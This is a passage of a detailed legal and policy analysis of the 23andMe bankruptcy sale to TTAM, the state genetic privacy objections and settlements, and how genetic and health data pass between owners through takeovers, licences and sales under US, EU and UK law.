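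The Federal Trade Commission asked for less. On March 31, eight days after the filing, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the U.S. Trustee that any buyer should agree to be bound by 23andMe's privacy policies and by the law. This was also the main idea of the Toysmart settlement. He did not ask that customers give new consent to the sale.

23andMe responded with its own expert, the law professor Fred Cate. The same court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) lists his report among the papers that Walsh reviewed. Walsh's opinion discussed Richards's report at length but did not mention Cate's.

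### A sale in two steps

TTAM's contract described an ordinary asset sale, in which 23andMe would sell the data directly to TTAM. It also let 23andMe switch to another structure, which the parties called the Equity Toggle. 23andMe made the switch on June 14, the day after TTAM won. It worked like this:

1. 23andMe creates a new company, known in the case as NewCo, and owns all of it.
2. NewCo buys the data and the rest of the business. It pays with a promissory note, a written promise to pay, which falls due when control of NewCo changes.
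3. 23andMe sells its whole stake in NewCo to TTAM.

TTAM ends up owning NewCo, which owns the data. The first sale is an asset sale within the same corporate family, and the second is an equity sale. The parties hoped that neither would trigger the state genetic privacy laws.

Most of the objecting states accepted this. Those in the joint group consented conditionally, on the grounds that 23andMe's former chief executive and largest shareholder was founding, funding and running the buyer, and that the data would not move or reach anyone new. Justin Leonard, a lawyer for Oregon, told Michigan Public that the outcome would satisfy the states' concerns. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it.

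### Bankruptcy law against state law

Walsh first had to decide whether those five states' laws mattered. 23andMe and TTAM argued that they did not, because section 363(b)(1) mentions other laws only in its second branch, where the court approves a sale after an ombudsman's review. They concluded that a company whose sale fits its own privacy policy can ignore state law.

No court had accepted this theory, and Walsh rejected it. The two branches limit a company's power to sell, and meeting one limit does not remove the others. Congress passed this rule in 2005 together with one on sales by nonprofits, and could have written an exemption from state law if it had wanted one. A House committee report on the bill stated that the section "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law".

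He also imagined two bankrupt companies, one with no privacy policy and one with a policy that forbids some sales and allows others. The first should have more freedom, since it has promised its customers nothing, but under 23andMe's theory only the second could ignore state law. Another example was a state law that stops businesses from selling customer records to people convicted of identity theft. Under 23andMe's argument, a bankrupt company with a loose enough privacy policy could sell to them anyway.

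This part of the ruling is the most useful for customers of other companies, because if the theory had succeeded, one sentence in a privacy policy would have been enough to override every state genetic privacy law in a bankruptcy sale.

### The five statutes

All five laws require a company that sells DNA tests to the public to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring or disclosing their genetic data. Nobody disputed that agreeing to the terms at sign-up falls short of this requirement. The disagreement was about who counts as a recipient of the data.

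| State | Consent needed before the data goes to | Exceptions in the statute | Further argument by the state | Walsh's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | a "third party" | Service providers | The state's general privacy law treats affiliates as part of a business and the genetic law does not, so here they are third parties | The ordinary meaning of "third party" leaves out affiliates |
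| Kentucky, Tennessee | any "person" | Vendors and service providers | None on the statute that he treated separately | |
| Texas | any "person" | Vendors and service providers | Customers have a property right in their samples and results | They keep that right and can use it by deleting their accounts |
| Utah | any "person" | Vendors and service providers | TTAM would use the data beyond the main purpose of the testing service | TTAM would run the service as 23andMe had |

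Walsh found that the sale was a transfer of the data because 23andMe gave up its interest in the data when NewCo bought it, even if no file moved. He found no disclosure, because the same employees would handle the data before and after the sale.

The case then depended on whether NewCo was a "person" or "third party". Read literally, "person" covers almost anyone, and Walsh showed that this reading is unworkable. An employee is a person, so a testing company would need consent from all of its customers each time it hired someone to work with their data. He made similar points about subsidiaries. Suppose that California required an expensive kind of encryption, and a company moved its Californian customers' data into a new subsidiary to avoid paying to encrypt everyone else's. It would be odd if the company needed the Californians' permission to protect their data better.

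He concluded that the laws contain an unwritten exception for transfers within a corporate family. It covers a transfer that keeps the testing business running or improves privacy, as long as it does not adversely affect customers. It would not cover an employee who copies data to steal it, or a company that moves data into an affiliate that markets drugs. He held that NewCo fell within the exception.

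The sale of NewCo to TTAM was simpler because none of the statutes restricts changes in a testing company's ownership. Walsh guessed that legislators had not wanted to cut young companies off from investors.

The states asked the judge to consider the sale's result rather than its steps, since TTAM would end up controlling the DNA data of millions of people who had never agreed to that. He answered that the result could not settle whether the sale broke the statutes, because a direct sale to TTAM's own subsidiary might violate them while other ways of reaching the same result would not.

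### Who owns a Texan's DNA

Texas also objected that 23andMe was selling Texans' property free of their claims to it. The state's statute gives people a property right in their samples and test results, and the right to "exercise exclusive control" over their use, including disclosure.

Walsh replied that 23andMe was selling only what it owned. If a Texan owned her saliva sample before the sale, she would still own it afterwards, with TTAM holding it. He also read the property right alongside the consent rule in the same law, which lets companies pass data to vendors without consent. If the property right banned every disclosure without consent, it would contradict that exception.

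His last point was that people exercise control by doing something. An air-traffic controller who wants a plane to climb has to tell the pilot. Likewise, he thought, a customer controls her data by deleting it or opting out, and one who does nothing has not exercised the right.

This is the least convincing step in the opinion. Property owners do not normally have to act to keep others from dealing with their property. Someone who leaves a coat in a theater's cloakroom has not agreed to let the theater's next owner have it, though she may not mind if the new owner keeps looking after it. Walsh's reading of the vendor exception better supports the same result, and it doesn't require customers to be vigilant.

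### The plan that needed no consent

23andMe had a third route in reserve, the Plan Toggle. Instead of selling anything under section 363, it could propose a Chapter 11 plan that made TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself. The data would never leave the company, even for a subsidiary, so the state laws would not apply. 23andMe estimated that preparing a plan would take months and cost it $20 million or more. Walsh found this figure plausible but noted that there was no direct evidence for it.

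The fallback strongly influenced his decision. He agreed that either of Richards's first two options would protect customers well. But he expected that if he ordered 23andMe to ask for consent, the parties would choose the plan instead. Customers would then not be asked for consent, creditors would have less money, and TTAM's additional privacy promises, such as not sharing personal information with insurers, would not apply, because the contract attached them only to the other routes.

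A rough calculation supports him. At $23 each, $20 million is the price of about 850,000 customers, less than 7% of the 13 million. If more than that share failed to answer a consent request, the plan would cost the buyer less than asking. The calculation treats every customer as equally valuable and attributes the whole price to the data, but companies that ask millions of people to opt in by email can expect far more than 7% to ignore them. Wojcicki testified that losing the customers in California and Texas alone would undo about three years of growth.

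### How well the reasoning holds up

At a later hearing, California's lawyer Bernard Eskandari told Walsh, "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The state attorney general's office said the sale "does not comply" with California's genetic privacy law, according to ASCP's *California AG Says Sale Of 23andMe Does Not Comply With State Law* (2025). In a letter from a consumer group, *Public Citizen Urges California AG to Investigate Former 23andMe CEO's Acquisition*, Branch argued that the transfer violated the spirit of that law and apparently its text.

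The states' case is strongest on NewCo. Walsh's examples show that a testing company must be able to move data to its own staff and subsidiaries, but in each example the data stays within the corporate group. 23andMe created NewCo to sell it, and the note that NewCo gave for the data fell due when NewCo changed owners. A rule that protects ordinary reorganization need not protect a subsidiary that exists only to transfer data to a buyer. Walsh called the transaction "a sale of customer data only in a technical sense", but the states could answer that it differed from an ordinary sale only on a technicality.

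The judge would reply that the exception is limited. He considered the transfer harmless because customers would deal with the same business, staff and policies, under the woman who had co-founded the company. Those facts would have been different with Regeneron, and a sale to a drug company might have been much closer to his own example of data moving to an affiliate that markets drugs. He didn't have to decide that question because Regeneron was only the backup bidder by then. Several states reserved their objections to a sale to Regeneron.

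The Plan Toggle has no such limits. As Walsh read the statutes, any buyer could take over the company through a plan without asking customers, whatever it intended to do with the business, though it would still have to obey state limits on using the data afterwards. A solvent company's owners could do much the same by selling their shares. Loeb & Loeb's lawyers similarly wrote that there would have been no such proceeding if 23andMe had sold itself a year earlier. The gap is therefore in the state laws, which regulate transfers of data but not changes of control. Walsh wrote that reasonable people might want to ban sales of genetic data altogether, but that legislators had not done so.

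### Fifteen days to stop the sale

Sale orders normally take effect after 14 days, so that opponents can seek a stay. 23andMe asked Walsh to waive the delay because the company was losing money daily and paying 14% interest on its bankruptcy loan. He shortened the delay to 10 days, ending on July 7.

Walsh refused California's request for a longer pause. The federal district court then paused the sale for a few days while it considered the state's request. On July 10, District Judge Matthew Schelp ruled that California had not shown that Walsh had abused his discretion, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025). Schelp kept the pause in place until just before midnight on July 11 to give the state time to try the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. That attempt also failed, and the sale closed early on July 12, according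 to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, from 23andMe's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

After that, challenging the sale could achieve little, because the Bankruptcy Code protects a good-faith buyer once a sale closes, and the court had found in the sale order that TTAM was one. California had tried to prevent this by arguing that NewCo paid nothing of value, because its note came from a company with no assets. Walsh answered that NewCo would receive assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the same moment it handed over the note.

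The states gave up the remaining challenges that summer. On July 30 a group of them dropped their suit over who owned the data (Mealey's, *After 23andMe's Bankruptcy Sale, States Drop Suit Over Genetic Data Ownership*, 2025). On August 11 California and the other parties agreed to end the Eighth Circuit appeal, with each side paying its own costs (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). The Eighth Circuit therefore never decided whether Walsh had read the five statutes correctly, and no court ruled on the common-law claim to control one's own DNA data. Other bankruptcy judges may find his opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

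### Paying for the breach

The sale left 23andMe, by then called Chrome Holding Co., with cash and many claims against it. In early 2026 Walsh approved a fund to settle most American customers' claims over the breach. In July he authorized a second payment of $32.46 million, after an earlier one of $14.29 million, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). The total of $46.75 million would come to less than $7 each if divided equally among all 6.9 million people in the breach.

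On May 28, 2026, California sued Chrome Holding in a San Francisco court over the breach, which had exposed data on 855,541 Californians by the California Attorney General's count. Walsh ruled on July 10 that the state could not seek money, because 23andMe's Chapter 11 plan had closed off such claims, but that it could still seek other remedies. The state argued that bankruptcy courts would become a haven for wrongdoers if they could block state enforcement. Walsh disagreed that the plan had created a haven, and held that in any case California had taken part in the bankruptcy and had missed its chance to contest the court's power there. The lesson for other regulators is that a state that wants penalties from a bankrupt company has to press its claim inside the bankruptcy.

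Four days later a coalition of 42 attorneys general settled their own claims for $18 million. The Maryland Attorney General's office explained that the estate had limited funds and many competing claims. It also credited the states with winning better sale terms, including TTAM's agreement to offer deletion rights. Customers already had those rights under 23andMe's policy, so the agreement partly preserved existing rights.

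In October, despite the July ruling, California secured $6.01 million from the estate, subject to court approval. That brought the three settlements to about $70 million (Maxwell, 2026, *23andMe to Pay $70 Million In Victim and State Settlements*), a little under a quarter of what TTAM paid. Under the California deal, customers also keep the right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*).

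### The data since the sale

TTAM has renamed itself 23andMe Research Institute and still sells DNA tests. It had about 13 million users in June 2026, roughly as many as at the time of the sale, so the change of owner does not seem to have caused a second wave of deletions as large as the first. More than 11 million people are in its research program. It appointed a privacy advisory board in October 2025, as it had promised in the sale.

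Its research relies increasingly on AI. *PRSformer* (Dibaeinia, German and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts disease from individual genotypes at the scale of millions of records. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and unlike an ordinary polygenic score it can learn how variants act in combination. The researchers presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that takes submissions in May, so they must have done most of it before the sale closed in July. The model presumably passed to TTAM with the rest of the business.

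A second model predicts a person's next likely health problem by treating their medical history as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text. The institute also worked with the drug company Johnson & Johnson to build a model that identifies people whose depression is likely to resist treatment. That model uses 101 self-reported facts from customers and no genetic data. According to 23andMe's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026), it identified people at high risk 78% of the time, which shows how useful the surveys are on their own. In a separate lung cancer study, the institute and Lifebit, a data-platform company, give approved researchers free access to participants' de-identified genetic and clinical data.

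The institute has also begun to collect more data. In March 2026 it released a test version of its AI Health Summary, which combines a customer's genetics with blood tests and lifestyle data to produce recommendations (Hur, 2026). In May it announced a partnership with HealthEx that lets customers connect their medical records to their genetic profiles. 23andMe (2026) reports that its testing program has more than 30,000 customers. Customers must agree before HealthEx shares anything, and can stop sharing at any time.

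Walsh had warned that TTAM might take the business in a direction that customers did not expect, though he thought that state limits on the use of genetic data reduced the risk somewhat. The institute says it has so far continued the same kinds of research as the old business, adding newer models and an optional link to medical records. Wojcicki told Bloomberg that she hoped to reach 100 million users, almost eight times the present number, and that "particularly in an AI world, you want hundreds of millions" (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users* (2026)).

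## Takeovers, share sales and data licences

A judge, an ombudsman and more than 30 states examined the 23andMe sale before it closed. When a solvent company is sold, no judge has to approve the deal, and often nobody has to ask the customers. Ram and colleagues expect the next buyer of genetic data to be unrelated to the seller, which may leave customers with fewer protections than 23andMe's customers had.

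### Three routes to the same data

A company that wants another company's data can buy the data, buy the company, or pay for permission to use the data.

After an asset sale, the buyer must keep the seller's promises about the data if the contract or privacy law requires it, so regulators pay close attention to the contract's wording.

After an equity sale, the company's privacy policy still applies, but the new owner chooses the directors, and the directors can rewrite the policy.

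A licence leaves the data with the company that collected it and lets someone else use it for a fee. Several drug companies can license the same dataset at once, and some receive copies. The licensee makes promises to the licensor, such as not to trace records back to people, but a customer usually can't enforce them.

| Route | Who has the data afterwards | What notice people usually get | What binds the new user |
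|---|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | The buyer | An email or a new privacy policy; some genetic privacy laws require consent | The purchase contract, privacy law and, in the Federal Trade Commission's view, the seller's promises |
| Equity sale | The same company, under a new owner | Often only a press release | The company's existing policy, until the new owner changes it |
| License | The original company, and often the licensee too | Usually none beyond the original consent form | The license contract |

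HIPAA gives hospitals and clinics a similar freedom. A provider does not need patients' authorization to pass their records to another provider that is taking over its business. The buyer must then follow HIPAA too, so patients keep most of their legal protection.

*Amendment ID: S2608-36-R2*, proposed in the Massachusetts Senate, would require the buyer to tell people, after the deal, who had acquired their data and which privacy policies applied. This notice would come too late for anyone who wanted to leave before the deal.

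### When a sale is not a "sale"

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* counts 23 states that now have comprehensive privacy laws. These laws generally let people refuse the sale of their personal data. They define a sale as an exchange of data for money or, in many states, anything else of value. One of the most common exceptions to this definition covers takeovers.

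Under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, which has typical wording, a company does not "sell" personal data when it transfers the data as an asset in a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar transaction in which the recipient takes control of all or part of the company's assets. The exception also covers proposed deals, so a bidder can inspect data before buying. Companies therefore don't need to offer customers an opt-out when they pass data to an acquirer, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, points out.

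If a customer has opted out of the sale of her data, the company can't sell her record to a data broker. The broker can still get her record, along with everyone else's, by buying the whole company.

There is a reasonable case for the exception, because most customers want the service to continue and a takeover would be hard to complete if the buyer had to leave out everyone who had opted out. But the usual wording doesn't require the buyer to be in the same business, a condition the FTC imposed in the Toysmart settlement. It also refers to "all or part" of the assets, so a seller could argue that selling a database alone qualifies. The words "merger" and "acquisition" suggest a larger deal, but they don't clearly rule this out.

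California attaches more conditions. Its exception applies only if the buyer's later use of the data is materially consistent with what people were told, and otherwise the buyer must give notice, according to a comparison of state laws by Byte Back (2022), a privacy law blog. Under the text of the law reproduced by Proteus-Cyber, this notice does not permit retroactive policy changes that would violate the state's ban on unfair practices. Since January 2025, the buyer must also honor opt-outs that Californians made to the seller, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. So in California, the broker in the example could get the customer's record but could not resell it. The law covers only for-profit businesses, so it normally wouldn't apply to a nonprofit buyer.

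The five genetic privacy laws in the 23andMe case have no written exception for mergers, but an ordinary equity sale does not trigger them.

### Does Delaware's ban reach a takeover?

Delaware has just passed one of the strictest American rules on selling sensitive data, a category that includes genetic data. Governor Matt Meyer signed the law, HB 380, on September 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Baker Donelson's *The Delaware Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists four conditions that a seller must meet:

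- the sale is strictly necessary to provide something the customer asked for;
- the company gives clear notice beforehand;
- the customer actively consents;
- the company keeps a record of the consent for five years.

Even with consent, companies must meet the necessity test, and Consumer Reports expects that they rarely will. Maryland bans such sales altogether.

Even so, the Delaware rule almost certainly does not stop a takeover. It bars a company from disclosing sensitive data "in a sale of personal data", as quoted by CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, in its objections to the bill. The existing definition of a sale excludes transfers in a merger. CCIA and the Future of Privacy Forum both describe a change to another exception, for services the customer has requested. Neither mentions a change to the merger exception, though CCIA would have had good reason to object to one.

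According to Legilist's *HA 2 to HB 380* (2026), the House passed an amendment by voice vote in May that narrowed the rule from any disclosure of sensitive data to disclosure in a sale. Under the earlier wording, a company that handed its genetic database to a buyer in a merger might have had to meet all the conditions, but the amendment seems to have ruled that out.

The new law may still help customers after a takeover. It will apply to any third party, however small, that acquires personal data from a company the law already covers. It also requires a contract that limits the recipient to specified purposes, and a check on how the recipient handles data. These duties cover disclosures generally, so they may apply to an asset sale even where the sale rule does not. They are less likely to apply to an equity sale, because Delaware treats a company that owns more than half of another's voting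 shares as an affiliate rather than a third party. A new parent company can therefore receive the data without a "sale" or a disclosure to a third party.

The act also does not apply to de-identified data, health information covered by HIPAA, or identifiable information used in research under the federal rules on human subjects. Some of the data that a drug company would pay most for could fall into these categories.

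### Changing the promise after the purchase

A buyer that has agreed to keep the old privacy policy can still try to replace it later. The main federal limit is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's position is that a company breaks this law if it doesn't get people's consent before applying a material policy change to data it has already collected. A change is material if it would matter to a customer's decisions.

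Under the legal test, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Retroactive policy changes fit the second condition well, because the company already has the customer's DNA and she can no longer avoid the new policy by not buying the DNA test.

The leading genetic case involves Vitagene, which sold DNA test kits with health and ancestry reports and renamed itself 1Health.io in 2020. From 2017 it told customers that it would share their sensitive information only in limited circumstances, such as with their doctor or the testing laboratory. In 2020 it rewrote its policy to allow sharing with more kinds of recipient, including supermarket chains and supplement makers. According to the FTC, it applied the new policy to existing customers without notifying them or asking for their consent.

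The commission relied on its unfairness power to challenge the changes, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted. Under the settlement, announced in June 2023, the company paid $75,000 and had to get customers' express consent before sharing health data with third parties, whether it had collected the data before or after the changes. It also had to make any buyer of all or part of its business agree by contract to follow the order, which the company might otherwise have avoided by selling the business.

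The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory. The FTC announced the settlement about three years after the policy changed. The commission also doesn't always act. Two years before WhatsApp began sharing phone numbers with Facebook, Jessica Rich warned both companies that they needed users' active consent before using existing data in ways that broke WhatsApp's promises. But WhatsApp gave existing users 30 days to opt out of some uses, and the FTC brought no case specifically about this.

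The rule still lets a buyer apply a new policy to new customers and do anything the old policy already allowed. A new owner of 23andMe, for example, could probably train a model for a new product without changing the company's policy. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms so that they could use customers' data for AI, but a company whose terms are vague enough doesn't need to rewrite them.

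The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits, such as 23andMe's buyer. Protection of 23andMe customers' data therefore depends more on state law and on the promises in the purchase contract and the court's order than it would with a commercial buyer.

### Four databases and their owners

Several large collections of genetic or health data have changed owners since 2010. Nearly all the deals in this table were sales of companies, not of data alone.

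| Collection | Date | Buyer | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| deCODE genetics | January 2010 | Saga Investments | The Icelandic subsidiary and drug programs of a bankrupt American parent |
| deCODE genetics | December 2012 | Amgen | The company, for $415 million |
| GEDmatch | December 2019 | Verogen | The genealogy website, for an undisclosed price |
| GEDmatch | January 2023 | Qiagen | Verogen, including GEDmatch, for $150 million |
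| Ancestry | December 2020 | Blackstone | The company, for $4.7 billion |
| Paige | August 2025 | Tempus AI | The company, for $81.25 million |

**deCODE** studies the genes of Icelanders, who have unusually good family records. Its American parent company filed for bankruptcy in November 2009, but the Icelandic subsidiary that owned the research, samples and data, Íslensk erfðagreining, did not. Saga, backed by two venture capital firms that had been early investors in deCODE, bought the subsidiary's shares through the American court. The subsidiary therefore still owned the data after the bankruptcy sale. Amgen, a drug company, bought deCODE nearly three years later.

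By then about 140,000 Icelanders had taken part, so Amgen paid nearly $3,000 per participant, compared with the $23 per customer that TTAM paid for 23andMe. Amgen's price also covered laboratories, staff and a list of possible drug targets, but medical histories and family trees made each record far more useful. deCODE's laboratory and founder stayed in Reykjavik, and local regulators kept their authority over the company. In 2013 Iceland's data protection authority refused to let deCODE estimate the genotypes of about 280,000 people who had never agreed to take part. Amgen's purchase had not given deCODE the right to do this. deCODE stopped selling its consumer DNA test, deCODEme, soon after the takeover.

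Two amateur genealogists ran **GEDmatch** as a free site where people could upload DNA results from any company. Police used it to identify the Golden State Killer in 2018. After a dispute over another police search, the owners excluded every profile from such searches unless its user opted in. A few months later, they sold the site to Verogen, which makes DNA technology for crime laboratories. When existing users next logged in, they had to accept new terms or remove their data.

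Verogen kept the opt-in rule for criminal investigations, but in 2021 it began to include users who had opted out of police matching in searches to identify human remains. Many of them might have agreed if asked, but some murder investigations start with an unidentified body, so the two kinds of search are not fully separate. Two years later Qiagen, a Dutch supplier of laboratory equipment, bought Verogen, and control of the site changed again without users having to upload or sign anything.

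The private equity firm Permira led a $1.6 billion buyout of **Ancestry** in 2012. Silver Lake and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, bought stakes in 2016 at a valuation of $2.6 billion. Blackstone bought control in 2020, when the company had 18 million people in its DNA network. The price worked out at about $260 per person, far more than the price per 23andMe customer, mainly because Ancestry had more than three million paying subscribers to its family-history records. Blackstone said that it would not have access to users' data.

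Two customers sued Blackstone under an Illinois genetic privacy law that lets individuals sue. They argued that Blackstone's purchase of Ancestry must have forced Ancestry to disclose their genetic information. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in Bridges v. Blackstone (2023), because an ordinary corporate acquisition does not by itself imply that anyone handed over test results. The ruling leaves room for a case with evidence that a buyer obtained the data, but customers would struggle to find that evidence before suing because outsiders seldom see what a parent company can access.

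Tempus AI, a health-data company, bought **Paige** in the clearest recent purchase of a health dataset for AI. Paige made software that looks for cancer in images of tissue. Its collection included almost 7 million digitized slides, with associated clinical and molecular data, from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. Tempus said the purchase would speed up its work on a large AI model for cancer. It paid at most about $12 a slide, since the price also covered the rest of the business. Earlier that year, Tempus had bought Ambry Genetics, which tests people for inherited cancer risks, for about $600 million.

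The patients were never Paige's customers, so they had no accounts to close. Paige held the slides under a license from the hospital. Such a license may forbid the licensee to transfer it, but a sale of the licensee's shares often doesn't count as a transfer unless the contract has a change-of-control clause. Only the hospital was in a position to negotiate that clause for its patients. It also had a financial interest in Paige, and some of its own staff publicly criticized that interest in 2018.

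### What a license gives away, and how long it lasts

In 2018 the drug company GSK took a $300 million stake in 23andMe and became, for four years, the only partner that could use 23andMe's database to look for drug targets. The two companies shared the costs and would share the profits. In 2022 GSK paid $50 million to extend the arrangement for a fifth year. In October 2023 it took a simpler licence, paying $20 million for a year of non-exclusive access to de-identified summary data.

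Such a summary reports, for example, how strongly each variant is associated with asthma across a large group of customers. It has no separate row for each person, so it exposes individuals much less than a genotype file would. If customers later withdraw, GSK doesn't have to discard the drug targets it has already found.

The one-year license would have run out before 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, unless the companies extended it. A longer license could still be in force when the licensor fails. Bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company "reject" a contract that both sides still have to perform, which means it stops performing and the other side is left with a claim for damages. In 1985 a federal appeals court held, in Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers, that a licensee whose license was rejected also lost the right to use the technology. Congress responded in 1988 with section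 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

This section lets the licensee either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights, including any exclusive rights, for the rest of the term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying full royalties, without deducting its losses. It gets the intellectual property only as it stood just before the bankruptcy. The failed company no longer has to supply updates, so a drug company could keep using the data it had licensed but could not demand new customers' records or follow-up surveys.

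Section 365(n) covers "intellectual property", which the Bankruptcy Code defines to include patents, copyrights and trade secrets but not data as such. Copyright doesn't protect facts, and a person's genotype is a fact. A dataset is therefore most likely to qualify as a trade secret, which requires the company to have kept it secret. There is a good argument that 23andMe's file qualifies, but a collection like openSNP would not because it is public.

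The Supreme Court has since made this problem less serious. In Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019), a trademark case, it held that rejecting a contract is a breach and does not cancel rights the company has already granted. A licensee not protected by section 365(n) can rely on that reasoning. A sale "free and clear" is a greater danger, because the buyer may argue that it ended the license. A New Jersey bankruptcy court rejected that argument in the Crumbs Bake Shop case in 2014 for licensees that had not consented to losing their rights, but other courts don't have to follow it, so a careful licensee objects before the sale.

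These rules protect the company that paid for the data, but customers have no comparable right to insist that the old restrictions continue. If nobody takes over the licensor's side of the contract, there may be no one to check whether the licensee destroys its copy on time or tries to identify people in it.

### Conditions from competition and security regulators

Regulators sometimes attach privacy conditions to a takeover even when privacy law would allow it. Google announced in 2019 that it would buy the fitness tracker maker Fitbit for $2.1 billion. The European Commission approved the deal under merger rules in December 2020, after Google promised not to use health data from European users' Fitbit devices for advertising. Google also had to store that data separately from its advertising data and let users refuse to have it used in other Google services. The promises last ten years,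 and the Commission can extend the advertising promise for up to ten more.

This is stronger protection than an ordinary privacy policy, because Google can't revise it alone and a trustee monitors compliance. But the commission was concerned with competition in advertising, and the promises cover little else. Google later required Fitbit users to move to Google accounts to keep using the service.

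In the United States, a foreign buyer may also face a national security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can recommend that the president block a deal, and it can negotiate conditions or push the owner to sell. A 2018 law also let it review some minority investments in companies with sensitive personal data. For most kinds of data, this usually applies only if the company holds or aims to hold records on more than a million people, but there is no minimum for identifiable genetic test results.

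PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with serious illnesses share their symptoms and treatments, is the best-known health example. iCarbonX, a Chinese company, took a majority stake in 2017, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) forced it to sell. UnitedHealth Group, an American company whose main business is health insurance, bought the site in 2019 and gained control of the patients' data. Some users may have worried more about an insurer holding their data than a Chinese company, but CFIUS considers national security, not users' wishes.

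CFIUS reviews investments in businesses, so a data license can fall outside its review. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers much of that gap. It applies to transactions that give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. "Bulk" means data on more than 100 people for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for health data. Unlike most privacy laws, the rule covers data even if the seller has de-identified or encrypted it.

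It bans data sales and licenses to those buyers outright. It also bans investment deals that would give them access to bulk genomic data, or to samples from which a laboratory could derive it, with exceptions for some passive investments. An American company that licenses bulk data to any other foreign buyer must include a contract clause forbidding resale to the listed countries.

The rule would not stop a buyer like Qiagen, unless it gave staff or a subsidiary in China access to the data. It also does not restrict American buyers at home, whatever they plan to do with the data. Shareholders of a company with 15 million customers' genotypes can therefore sell it to an American data broker, although the company cannot license the genotypes of more than 100 customers to a Chinese laboratory.

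## The same events under European and British law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. Britain kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR protects health and genetic data whatever kind of organisation holds it, and it also binds companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU. It has no special rules for companies that fail, so much depends on whether the data passes to a new "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use it.

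### What the new holder needs

Suppose a DNA-testing company sells its database, which includes the data of a woman in Dublin, to another company. The buyer becomes a new controller and needs its own legal basis for using her data under Article 6 of the GDPR. This could be her consent, a contract with her, or a "legitimate interest" that her interests don't outweigh. Such a basis may be enough for a shop's list of addresses, but it isn't enough for genetic data.

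Genetic and health data also fall under Article 9, which bans their use unless an exception applies. Neither a contract nor a business interest is an exception. The main exceptions in a case like hers are explicit consent, medical care, and scientific research under an EU or national law that provides safeguards.

A person's original consent will rarely cover the buyer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a consent request must name every controller that will rely on it, and a company can't know years in advance who will win a bankruptcy auction.

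The buyer must also respect purpose limitation, the rule against using data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting it. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if safeguards are in place, but the buyer still needs an Article 9 exception. Within a month of getting the data, the buyer must tell the customer who it is and what it plans to do with it. Researchers can skip individual notices if sending them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

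If the buyer relies on the customer's consent, she can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. Uses of the data before she withdraws consent stay lawful. She can usually have the data deleted too, unless deletion would seriously harm research that has another legal basis.

Germany's federal and state regulators, who meet as the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), applied these rules to company sales in *Übermittlungen personenbezogener Daten an die Erwerberin oder den Erwerber eines Unternehmens* (2024). They concluded that in an asset sale, customers' health data can go to the buyer only with informed, explicit consent. Selling a customer database on its own normally needs consent too, even if it holds nothing sensitive. Bidders generally may not see customers' personal data during negotiations, whereas the Delaware exception covers proposed deals. The seller can still hand over former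 customers' records that it has a legal duty to keep, but the buyer must store them separately and not use them for its own purposes.

The regulators found share sales mostly unproblematic because the controller stays the same. The consent rule therefore affects asset sales in health care and pharmaceuticals most, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2024) lists gene databases among the data affected. The resolution is the regulators' interpretation, and courts can disagree with it.

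A seller might try to avoid these rules by removing names. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in EDPS v SRB, that coded records are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The ruling helps a buyer of coded survey answers more than a buyer of genotype files, who could try to identify people by comparing the files with other DNA databases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its "Digital Omnibus", which would also make it easier to reuse data for research. The EU's data protection regulators urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new definition. If legislators adopt it, more buyers of de-identified data could argue that the GDPR doesn't bind them.

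### Who is responsible during an insolvency

In Britain, the company usually remains the controller after an insolvency practitioner takes charge. The High Court held in *In re Southern Pacific Personal Loans Ltd* (2013) that a lender's liquidators were not controllers of data the company had processed before its liquidation. It took the same approach in *Green v Group Ltd & Ors* (2019), finding that the administrators of Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, were not personally responsible for answering requests from people for their own data. The administrators had failed to sell the business, partly because the regulator had seized its computers without their knowledge, according to Mondaq's *UK High Court says no*.

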